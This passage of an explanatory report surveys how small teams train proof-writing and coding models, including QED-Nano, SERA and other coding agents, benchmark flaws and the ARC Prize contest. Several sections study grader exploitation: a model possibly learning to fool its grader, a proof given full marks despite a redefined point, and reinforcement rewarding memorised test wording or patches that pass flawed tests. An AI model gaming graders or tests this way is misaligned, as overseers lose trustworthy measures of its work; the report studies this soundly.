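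The team fine-tuned one version of the model on all 7,500 proofs and another on 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem. The version trained on the smaller set scored higher on IMO-ProofBench, so the team continued with reinforcement learning from there. The smaller set left out both wrong proofs and repeated problems, and either change may explain the improvement. LM Provers' model card, *QED Nano SFT*, mentions only the repetition. It says the fine-tuning took five hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

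Another comparison shows that DeepSeek's few thousand proofs were of almost no use to a model without Alibaba's post-training. The team fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-4B on the proofs and tried eight learning rates for each. On the benchmark ProofBench, the best average mark out of 7 was 0.29 for the version with only pre-training, 2.11 for the one that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and 2.85 for the one it had trained to reason at length.

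Fine-tuning also did some damage. None of the example texts was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the fine-tuned model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when it was failing. It repeated itself or rambled until it reached its length limit. Qu and colleagues compare this to the finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation models copy a teacher's style more than its substance.

### A cheap grader

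Each step of reinforcement learning produced 1,024 proofs, so the grader had to be fast as well as accurate. The team compared candidates by the error

$$E = \mathrm{mean}\,\bigl|(r - \bar r) - (r^* - \bar r^*)\bigr|$$

where $r$ is the candidate's mark for a proof, $r^*$ is the reference mark, and $\bar r$ and $\bar r^*$ are their averages over all proofs of the same problem. A grader that gives every proof 2 points too many has an error of zero. That is appropriate here, because GRPO subtracts the average too.

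When OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B graded 438 human-graded proofs, its error was 1.21 points out of 7 with the strictest instructions and 1.57 with the worst of the five sets the team tried. On proofs of the team's own problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference, its error was 1.19. The six times larger GPT-OSS-120B did hardly better, at 1.16. An error of 1.2 points is large for a single proof. Random errors mostly cancel out over many thousands of attempts, but if the grader consistently overlooks a certain kind of mistake, the model being trained may learn to make it.

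The team chose GPT-OSS-20B. At first, around 60 per cent of attempts hit the limit of about 50,000 tokens because fine-tuning had made the proofs too long. Reinforcement learning gradually shortened them.

According to the team's model card, published under the name LM Provers, training ran for 150 steps and took 96 H100 chips four days, or 9,216 chip-hours. That would be about $18,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Xu and colleagues assumed for VibeThinker. The full cost was much higher. The team also had the starting model attempt each of 5,000 problems 128 times to measure its difficulty. That made about 640,000 attempts, four times as many as in the reinforcement learning. Public computing programmes in the United States and Switzerland provided some of the chips, and Google Cloud donated credits for Gemini 3 Pro.

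### The reasoning cache

A model trained on answers of up to 50,000 tokens doesn't necessarily get better when it can write 500,000. Training rewarded it only for finishing within the limit, so it tends to stop early. If it continues, it must work from much longer texts than any it trained on, and it often repeats itself. Training on answers of 500,000 tokens would be extremely expensive.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, avoid this by dividing the work into turns:

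1. The model reads the problem $x$ and a summary of its work so far, which is empty at the start, and writes a reasoning trace.
2. It reads the problem, the old summary and the new trace, and writes a new summary of one or two paragraphs.
3. The software discards the trace and starts the next turn from the new summary.

If $z_R^{(t)}$ is the trace and $z_S^{(t)}$ the summary from turn $t$, then

$$z_R^{(t)} \sim \pi_\theta\bigl(\cdot \mid I_R,\, x,\, z_S^{(t-1)}\bigr), \qquad z_S^{(t)} \sim \pi_\theta\bigl(\cdot \mid I_S,\, x,\, z_R^{(t)},\, z_S^{(t-1)}\bigr)$$

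where $I_R$ and $I_S$ are the instructions to reason and to summarise. The last trace contains the answer. The total amount of reasoning grows with the number of turns, but the model never has to write more than one turn's worth at a time.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues found that models are more likely to solve a problem when they have a summary of an earlier attempt than when they start from nothing. The method relies on this difference. In one example, the model has to find square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. Its first attempt arrives at 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784. The summary records this candidate, and the model begins the next turn by checking it.

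Reinforcement learning can strengthen this ability. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason from summaries. They stored old summaries so that training could start in the middle of a long chain without regenerating the beginning. On problems from a November 2025 contest, the trained model's score rose from 40 per cent with 16,000 tokens, the budget used in training, to nearly 70 per cent with 512,000. The untrained model also improved in the same loop, but by less.

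The QED-Nano team trained the model with three turns and used a separate Qwen model to write the summaries, to save time. They also trained a version with ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison. The two versions scored about the same with a single turn, but the one trained inside the loop did better at every later turn. Its lead was largest within the first three turns, the number used in training.

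### What each stage added

The finished model can also use other scaffolds. In recursive self-aggregation (RSA), the model writes several solutions, then spends several rounds writing new sets in which each solution draws on a few random earlier ones. A judge model then picks a winner in a knockout tournament. In DeepSeekMath-V2's scaffold, the model repeatedly grades its own proofs and improves the best of them. The scores below are for QED-Nano on IMO-ProofBench.

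| Scaffold | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 94,000 |
| Reasoning cache, three turns | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's scaffold | 54.0% | 1,606,000 |
| RSA | 56.9% | 2,046,000 |

Qu and colleagues chose RSA for their main results partly because DeepSeek's scaffold lowers scores on problems that ask only for an answer. With that scaffold, QED-Nano's score on IMO-AnswerBench fell from 66 to 58 per cent, because the scaffold's instructions call for rejecting solutions that skip steps, even when the answer is right.

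The next table gives the scores after each stage.

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With RSA | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Reinforcement learning took about 230 times as many chip-hours as fine-tuning and added half a point on IMO-ProofBench. It added 12 and 10 points on the other two tests, while fine-tuning hardly helped on IMO-AnswerBench. DeepSeek's examples seem to have taught the model to write out a proof, which earns no credit on a test that checks only the answer.

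Reinforcement learning may have contributed more on IMO-ProofBench than the table credits to it. LM Provers report that the scaffold that lifts QED-Nano by 14 points or more barely improves the starting model, so training must have provided something that the scaffold needs. The advantage of the version trained inside the loop suggests that reinforcement learning provided at least part of it. The paper doesn't report results for the scaffold on the model after fine-tuning alone, which would settle the matter. Reinforcement learning also raised proof scores when applied directly to the starting model, so if it had come first, it might have produced some of the 19 points that the table credits to fine-tuning.

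### How close is it to Gemini 3 Pro?

IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. With so few problems, a score near 57 per cent has a standard error of up to 6 points, so the 1.8-point difference between QED-Nano and Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence that either model is better. The differences are larger on the other two benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro leads by 4 points on ProofBench and by 7 on IMO-AnswerBench.

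Only QED-Nano used a scaffold in this comparison. Without the scaffold, it scores 19 points below Gemini 3 Pro on IMO-ProofBench and only 2 points above GPT-OSS-20B, its own grader, which had no special training in proofs. A scaffold might raise Gemini 3 Pro's score too. The comparison also leaves out a newer rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026, which Qu and colleagues cite.

QED-Nano's developers say that, even with its scaffold, the model is at least three times cheaper to run than Gemini 3 Pro. But generating two million tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about $1.6\times10^{16}$ FLOP. That is more than the teacher needs for one full-length attempt of 128,000 tokens, if it uses 37 billion parameters per token as DeepSeek-R1 does. The small model saves memory more than computation. Its weights fit into 8 gigabytes, so a single ordinary graphics card can run it.

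Grading is a bigger worry, because Gemini 3 Pro marked all the proofs in the comparison, including its own, and had written the marking schemes that QED-Nano trained on. To check its marks, an experienced member of the team marked proofs of eight benchmark problems and of the six IMO 2025 problems, this time generated with DeepSeek's scaffold. The human marks are totalled below.

| Problems | QED-Nano | With scaffold | Maximum |
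|---|---|---|---|
| Five basic | 12 | 34 | 35 |
| Three advanced | 13 | 7 | 21 |
| IMO 2025 | 7 | 14 | 42 |

The evaluator found no clear sign that QED-Nano had learned to fool the grader, and mostly agreed with Gemini's marks. The one large exception was a proof of the second IMO problem that redefines the point $D$ as a number halfway through. Gemini gave it full marks, and the evaluator gave it 0. Another proof concludes that a function is convex from its first derivative, which it mislabels as the second, and the scaffold's own checks missed the error. QED-Nano's geometry proofs are often pages of algebra, which people also find hard to check. For one of the five basic problems, the evaluator gave up and trusted Gemini's mark.

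Fourteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the IMO result is hard to reconcile with the claim that QED-Nano matches its teacher, DeepSeekMath-V2. On the benchmark, QED-Nano with its scaffold scored 56.9 per cent and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9. On IMO 2025, QED-Nano got 14 of 42 points. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems, worth 35 points, when Shao and colleagues gave it a much larger search, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of every proof. Overall, QED-Nano comes close to Gemini 3 Pro on easier Olympiad problems if it can write twenty times as much as it otherwise would, but it remains far from a gold medal.

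Little is known about performance on other tasks. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but it also improved on a test of scientific reasoning, so the ability to work from summaries may carry over. LM Provers warn, however, that QED-Nano itself will probably produce nonsense outside mathematical proofs.

### Nomos-1 and Nvidia's gold medal

Nous Research has released the weights of Nomos-1, a 30-billion-parameter model for the same task, but not a detailed account of its training. Without scaffolds, Nomos-1 matches QED-Nano on IMO-ProofBench at 40.3 per cent, but trails it by 17 points on ProofBench and 18 on IMO-AnswerBench. On the five basic problems that the evaluator marked, Nomos-1 scored 21 points and QED-Nano scored 12. Nomos-1 wrote short, elegant proofs for three of them, but looped on the other two until it had used up its 260,000 tokens.

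Nvidia went much further with similar methods. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Nvidia entered in IMO 2026. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The system is based on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Nvidia made two specialist models from it, one by fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. Even Nvidia took its 414,890 training examples from a DeepSeek model, and more than half of them teach the student model to judge proofs rather than write them.

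| | QED-Nano | Nvidia's system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 550 billion |
| Fine-tuning examples | 4,300 | 414,890 |
| Chips for fine-tuning | 8 | 512 |
| Chips for reinforcement learning | 96 | 1,088 |
| Tokens per problem | 2 million | 385 million |

Nvidia's system also ran on newer, faster chips than the H100s that trained QED-Nano. It used about 4,800 chip-hours on the six problems, half as many as QED-Nano's entire reinforcement learning run. Per problem, it used roughly 2,600 times as much computation as QED-Nano does with RSA. The system had found the six proofs it submitted after less than a third of the tokens, so not all of that computation was necessary.

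Some of Nvidia's experiments also apply to small teams. On 30 test problems worth 210 points, the reinforcement learning specialist scored 135 with 128 attempts per problem and 139 with 256. When 64 longer attempts by the fine-tuned specialist replaced the second 128, the score was 159 with about the same number of tokens. Models trained differently fail on different problems, so adding a second model can help more than doubling the first model's attempts.

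Nvidia's results also give reason to doubt automatic marks. During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 of its checks rated it perfect. In a later test on 300 proofs, this rule let through 1 per cent of the incorrect proofs but also rejected 81 per cent of the correct ones. When 14 of 16 checks were enough, 17 per cent of the incorrect proofs got through. A jury of three closed models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, decided which proofs counted as correct in that test, and it makes mistakes too. Both Nvidia's checks and the jury gave the contest entry about 32 points, because they gave credit for two proofs that the official graders awarded only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that these models share a blind spot. If so, QED-Nano's benchmark scores, which all come from a single model's marks, are probably somewhat too high as well.

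A team with QED-Nano's budget could not repeat Nvidia's training, but Nvidia has released both specialists, their training data and 200 new Olympiad problems. The next team to build a small proof-writing model can therefore train it with a stronger teacher than QED-Nano had and test it on problems that are new to all earlier models.

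## Project reports on coding agents

Qu and colleagues needed a language model to grade QED-Nano's proofs. Software is simpler to grade, because a computer can run a repaired program and check what it does. This has drawn many teams to coding agents, which are language models with a scaffold for working on code.

In the standard task, the agent receives a repository (a project's files and their history) and an issue (a user's bug report or feature request). The agent views files, edits them and runs commands, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. It finishes by submitting a patch, which lists the lines to delete and add. The full record of its reasoning, actions and results is called its trajectory.

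The grader then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some check whether the patch solves the problem, since they fail on the original code and pass with the developers' own fix. Others already passed on the original code and check whether the patch broke anything. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most of these teams report, has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects.

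### Free problems, costly environments

Teams can build tasks for coding agents from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Developers who fix an issue usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that others review, and a good pull request includes tests. The issue serves as the problem, the change as a worked solution and the tests as the grader, so the team doesn't have to write any of them itself.

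Getting the old code to run is much harder. Each project needs particular versions of its language and libraries, and its own commands for installation and testing. If a test fails because a library is missing, the failure carries no information about the repair. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe the shortage of runnable environments as the bottleneck in training coding agents. Their team at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, automated the work:

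1. An agent explores a repository, tries to install it, and corrects its own installation script until the tests run.
2. The pipeline runs the tests with and without the developers' fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing.
3. It repeats the runs three times and drops tasks whose results change.
4. Three language models judge whether the issue contains enough information to solve the problem.

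Filtering kept 32,079 of about 580,000 candidate tasks, or one in 18. Anyone can download the remaining tasks with their environments, so a small team can skip much of this work. It still has to run an environment for every attempt its model makes during reinforcement learning.

### How SERA does without tests

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, removed the tests from the process. Their team at Ai2 had 32 chips and consisted of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers. They generated training examples from 121 codebases in four steps:

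1. The software picks a function and tells a teacher model that there is a bug connected with it, of a kind chosen at random from a list of 51. The instruction is deliberately vague, so the teacher often tidies the code or improves the documentation instead. This produces a trajectory and a patch, $P_1$.
2. The teacher reads its trajectory and describes the change as a pull request, following the format of an example from SWE-bench Verified.
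3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only this description, and tries to make the same change. This produces a second trajectory and a second patch, $P_2$.
4. The software compares the two patches line by line:

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of those changes, $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call any match between 0 and 1 soft verification. It checks whether the teacher can reproduce its own change from a description, but not whether the change was a good idea or the code still runs.

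Even this check turned out to matter little. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on up to 7,400 trajectories at several thresholds, and training on trajectories with no matching lines worked about as well as training on perfect matches. They suggest that a model can still learn from a failed repair how to find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit. Guha and colleagues had found the same for wrong answers in mathematics. However, with three runs per threshold, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one or two points.

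The teacher's reasoning mattered far more. A model trained on 4,200 complete trajectories scored 41 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the commands, the score was 23 per cent, about the same as the untrained model's 24.4. This is a strong reason to use an open-weight teacher, since developers of closed models often hide the reasoning. Shen's team used two teachers from Zhipu, GLM-4.5-Air and the larger GLM-4.6.

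They put the cost of beating earlier fully open agents at $2,000, including the training examples, and the cost of matching Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, at $9,000. The match depends on how much text the models may read at once:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 50.0% | 59.1% |
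| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 57.4% |

SERA-32B was never trained on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, while Devstral reaches 68 per cent with a context of 256,000 tokens. Users with enough memory for long inputs therefore get clearly better results from Devstral.

From curves fitted to their results, Shen and colleagues also calculate that their method is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith, an earlier method that plants bugs in working code and uses tests to check the repairs. With the same teacher, starting model and number of examples, a model trained on SERA's data scored 30.0 per cent and one trained on SWE-smith's data scored 25.3 per cent. But an older Qwen model trained on SWE-smith's data had scored 32.6 per cent, so a ranking of training data may hold for only one starting model.

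### Training on a private codebase

A method that needs no tests can work on any company's code. A model trained on that code would store its conventions in its weights, whereas a frontier model has to read them each time. Shen and colleagues used three public projects as stand-ins for private code, namely Django (a web framework), Sympy (an algebra system) and Sphinx (a documentation tool). They trained a separate model on 8,000 trajectories from each, at a cost of about $1,300.

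| Training | Django | Sympy | Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 general examples | 45.6% | 48.9% | – |
| 8,000 from the project | 49.9% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| 8,000 from the project, best filter | 52.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| Teacher, GLM-4.5-Air | 51.2% | 48.9% | 43.5% |

Shen and colleagues say that specialised models can match or exceed their teacher, but this depends on filtering out trajectories with long patches or long tool outputs. Without a filter, the specialised model scored below its teacher on all three projects. The best filter differed between projects, and the team compared filters on the same benchmark problems it used for its headline scores. The team has low confidence that the specialised model matches its teacher.

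The evidence for an advantage over general training data is stronger, at least on Django. The advantage might be larger on private code, because both models were very probably trained on a lot of Django code.

### Other routes, and the closed models

Most other teams kept the tests. DeepSWE, from the group behind DeepScaleR, used reinforcement learning without a teacher model. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses only fine-tuning, leaves the agent's mistaken steps out of the training loss, and moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues built 100,000 new tasks for their model, Scale-SWE-Agent, in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026). Huawei's CodeArts team instead selected a few hundred examples with a method called STITCH, described in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026).

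| Model | Starting model | Training | Cost or hardware | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | – | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego-32B, January 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning, 18,000 trajectories | – | 52.6% |
| SERA-32B, January 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning, 25,000 trajectories | $2,000 to $9,000 | 49.5% to 54.2% |
| Scale-SWE-Agent, February 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, 71,498 trajectories | – | 64.0% |
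| STITCH, 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning, 752 examples | At least 64 Huawei chips | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | Closed | – | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Closed | – | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | Closed | – | 80.0% |

None of these agents matches the closed models of its time. Scale-SWE-Agent comes closest, at 16 points below GPT-5.2 and 9 points below its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. The developers of that agent include researchers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Neither Scale-SWE-Agent nor STITCH comes from a small team, but small teams can copy their methods.

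To build their tasks, Zhao and colleagues used three agents to set up environments, write tests and describe the problems. They set up environments for at most ten pull requests per repository and tried each remaining pull request in the environment closest to it in time. DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks, and the team kept the attempts that passed. Fine-tuning on these attempts raised the starting model's score from 22 to 64 per cent.

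The new tasks accounted for nine points of that 42-point increase. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure to SWE-Gym, an older public set of about 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories, the score reached 54.8 per cent. Any team could therefore have gained the other 33 points by using public data and an open-weight teacher.

Starting scores need to be read as carefully as final ones, because the same model can score differently in different test setups. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-30B at 51.6 per cent with no further training, and Shen and colleagues list it at 45.0 per cent with a shorter input limit. In the CodeArts team's tests, it scored 26.6 per cent. Their scaffold accepts only shell commands, one at a time, and the model often failed to write valid ones before further training. STITCH raised the score to 43.4 per cent, which is lower than the model scores in other scaffolds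 without further training.

STITCH uses a simple statistical model to discard unpromising trajectories. A language model then scores parts of the rest, and training uses only the best parts. The method added about two points to each of two models with over 200 billion parameters, which needed less help with the commands.

The CodeArts team reports one win over a closed model. On 128 Java problems, its version of MiniMax M2.5, a 230-billion-parameter model, scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 39.1 for GPT-5.2. But the two models ran in different scaffolds, and the standard error of each score is over 4 points.

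### When the tests are wrong

Reinforcement learning depends on correct tests, and many tests are wrong. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined SWE-Gym one test condition at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for conditions that a correct repair might fail. For each such condition, the models wrote a different repair that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 55 per cent had a test that rejected a reasonable repair.

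One issue, for example, calls for a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't specify the wording, while the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, and the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only because of the wording. GRPO then reinforced the two successes, which taught the model to guess or remember a sentence.

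Such faults are especially common in tasks that look hard. Among the original tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74 per cent of those the starting model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of one such task raised successes from zero to seven out of eight.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. All the sets matched in difficulty except the one without unsolved tasks, which was easier.

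| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without unsolved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Checked | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Checked, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on checked tasks gave better results than training on the original ones, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on checked tasks gained more than every run on original tasks, so the benefit is probably real, though modest. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, as many teams do, brought no such gain. GRPO learns almost nothing from those tasks, and the harmful faults are in tasks that the model sometimes solves.

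Wrong repairs can also pass the tests. At least 26 per cent of the passing patches broke something the tests did not cover. Extra tests caught about a quarter of these patches, but training with the extra tests made no clear difference to the scores.

These results are consistent with SERA's finding that training on unverified examples works as well as training on verified ones. SERA's model learns by imitating a stronger teacher model, whose attempts include useful steps even when the repair fails. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the test result.

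The first row of the table shows that Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.2 per cent before Zhang and colleagues trained it, more than SERA-32B or SWE-Lego-32B, which have over three times as many parameters. Alibaba introduced the Qwen3.5 series in February 2026, a month after both agents appeared. The comparison is rough, because the test conditions differ and the benchmark's problems have had more time to enter the newer model's training data. Still, after a small team spends months on a specialist model, the next free general model may do better.

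### What SWE-bench Verified can still show

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using the benchmark. OpenAI had examined the 27.6 per cent of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, and the best closed models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

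Closed models near the ceiling of this benchmark can hardly improve their scores, while a small team's agent at 50 or 60 per cent has plenty of room to improve. The gap in scores can therefore shrink even if the gap in ability does not.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Zhao and colleagues kept the benchmark's repositories out of their training tasks, but their agent may still have had some exposure through its starting model or teacher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

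OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July 2026, frontier models' scores on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Zhang and colleagues' results on a revised version show why a second benchmark is useful. Training on the original SWE-Gym tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by three points but did not improve the score on SWE-bench Pro, which uses different programming languages and a different scaffold. The SWE-rebench project continually collects recent issues so that older models cannot have trained on them.

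### Small models in daily coding

METR's maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed tests, which shows that passing tests is not enough to make a repair acceptable. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an October report by independent researcher Jain (2026), describes his attempt to use small open-weight models for everyday programming.

Much of his work went into connecting the models to coding tools. Some models described a command instead of issuing it, and one faulty connection lost the name of the folder that the agent was working in. Replies could also be slow to start. In one set of sessions, the model typically took 69 seconds to begin a reply when it had to read a long conversation from scratch, but under 3 seconds when the software had saved most of the model's earlier processing. Shen and colleagues warn that tool connections can also cause problems for SERA, because even small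 differences in the format of tool results can make it check finished edits over and over.

Jain then had Claude Opus 5.5 either write code itself or delegate the writing to a compressed model with about 30 billion parameters and review the result. The tasks were small TypeScript jobs with hidden tests, and Jain ran each one three times per method.

| | Claude alone | Qwen3-Coder writes | Nemotron Cascade 2 writes |
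|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 5 tasks | 15 of 15 | 12 and 14 of 15 | – |
| Second set, 15 tasks | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 |

Qwen3-Coder has two results on the first set because Jain tried two ways of delegating. The second set had stricter rules. The small model had one attempt and two minutes, and it could not rename a function's parameters. Jain's checker rejected 36 pieces of code only because the model had removed an underscore from the start of a name, which would not affect ordinary callers of the function. When he later ran the hidden tests on them, 19 passed. Accepting those would raise Qwen3-Coder to at most 12 of 45 and Nemotron to at most 19, still far behind Claude.

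The results also call for caution because an AI system helped write the tasks and tests, and Jain reran 16 sessions that a spending limit had stopped. If those sessions count as failures, the score for Claude alone drops to 37 of 45 and Nemotron's to 8. More importantly, the small models on the second set wrote a single patch from the files they received and could not run the code and correct it, as a coding agent can. SERA or Scale-SWE-Agent might do considerably better on the same tasks.

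Delegation didn't save money either. At list prices, Claude cost about 14 cents per success on the first set and 15 cents on the second when it worked alone. When it delegated, its instructions and reviews cost 20 or 21 cents per success on the first set and $1.31 on the second set with Nemotron, not counting the cost of running the small model.

The opposite division of labour, in which a small model searches the repository and frontier models write the repairs, may work better. Jain cites one such system, called Scrouting. It solved 159 of 266 tasks and the best single frontier model solved 158, but Scrouting cost about a fifth as much per solved task.

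## Contests and fresh tests

The teams behind QED-Nano and the coding agents chose their own benchmarks and ran the tests themselves, mostly on problems that anyone can download. A contest removes some of these choices. If the problems are new or hidden, a team can hardly have trained on them. If every entry gets the same hardware and time, nobody can win by using more compute during the test. If someone else scores the entries, a team cannot report only its best run or pick a lenient grader.

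Not every contest meets all three conditions.

| Test | New or hidden problems | Fixed budget | Outside scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize contest (grid puzzles) | Hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Johan Land's system on the same kind of puzzle | Hidden, but already sent to commercial models | No | Yes |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | New and hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Humanize Olympiad Agents (2026 Olympiads) | New, but published before the test | No | Partly |
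| NanoGPT speedrun (fast pre-training) | No | Fixed hardware | Public code that others can rerun |

The budgets cover only the test. A team may spend as much as it likes on training beforehand, and several of the winners work for Nvidia.

### Grid puzzles on four small chips

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets that François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to draw the matching second grid with every cell correct. No two puzzles share a rule, and none needs language or knowledge of the world. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle in the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public.

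The annual contest is for individuals and small teams. Under the 2025 rules, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes them, each entry ran without internet access on four Nvidia L4 chips and had to solve 240 unseen puzzles. Scores on half of the puzzles, the semi-private set, appeared on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other half, the private set, decided the final ranking. Using a separate set for the final ranking matters because a team can slowly tune its system to a leaderboard through repeated entries, even if it never sees the questions. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten each.

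The best methods for the first set of puzzles used to search through combinations of hand-written operations such as flipping or rotating a grid. They solved roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and entries that trained a language model during the test raised this to over 40, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) recounts. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces this test-time training to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023. A typical version works like this:

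1. Before the contest, the team fine-tunes a small language model on public puzzles and on artificial ones.
2. During the contest, the software takes the example pairs of one hidden puzzle, say three of them, and hides the second grid of one pair. This gives a practice question with a known answer.
3. It makes many more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours.
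4. It fine-tunes the model on these questions for a short time.
5. The model answers the real question, and the software discards the new weights before the next puzzle.

The method produces a new specialist model for each puzzle. This is not cheating, because the model trains only on the examples that every solver sees.

Choosing two answers to submit is a problem in itself. The team that called itself the ARChitects, whose 2024 entry the next year's winner built on, scored each candidate answer $y$ to a puzzle $P$ by

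$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_j p_\theta\bigl(\varphi_j(y) \mid \varphi_j(P)\bigr)$$

where $\varphi_j$ is one of the rotations, reflections or other changes. A correct answer should look plausible from every angle. With eight versions of a grid, an answer that has a probability of 0.5 in all eight scores 0.0039. An answer with 0.9 in seven of them but only 0.001 in the eighth scores 0.0005 and loses.

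The winner in 2025, NVARC, combined the ARChitects' approach with a large amount of artificial training data. It solved 24.03 per cent of the private puzzles at $0.20 each, or about $48 for a full run. The runner-up, a new system from the ARChitects, reached 16.53 per cent. According to Nvidia, NVARC is a team of two of its employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, and used a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters, though their employer has plenty of chips.

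### A network with 7 million parameters

The prize for the best paper went to somebody with far less computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and is not a language model at all. It repeatedly revises a complete answer. The network holds three things: the question $x$, its current answer $y$, and a scratchpad $z$ of numbers that need not correspond to any answer. Each round has two steps:

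1. Update the scratchpad six times, with $z \leftarrow f(x, y, z)$.
2. Update the answer once, with $y \leftarrow f(y, z)$.

The same two-layer network $f$ does both jobs. Three such rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. Training compares the model's answer with the correct one after each step, so it learns to improve whatever draft it has reached. Reusing the same layers many times gives a tiny network some of the power of a very deep one, without the extra parameters that would let it memorise a small training set.

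TRM trained on only 1,000 examples from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and solved 87.4 per cent of the 423,000 test puzzles. Doubling the number of layers and halving the updates per round lowered this to 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting but has no theory to explain the result. DeepSeek-R1 and two other language models scored zero on the same test. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the language models had to answer without running code, and an ordinary Sudoku program solves such puzzles easily. TRM's abilities are also very narrow. The version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, which required a version with a different kind of layer.

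On ARC, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on the first set and 7.8 per cent on the second, beating Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0 and 4.9) but trailing xAI's Grok 4 (66.7 and 16.0). Its training took about three days on four H100 chips, or about 288 chip-hours, which would cost under $600 at $2 per chip-hour. TRM also has to train on each puzzle's examples to learn a separate code for that puzzle, whereas the language models attempted each puzzle without prior training on it.

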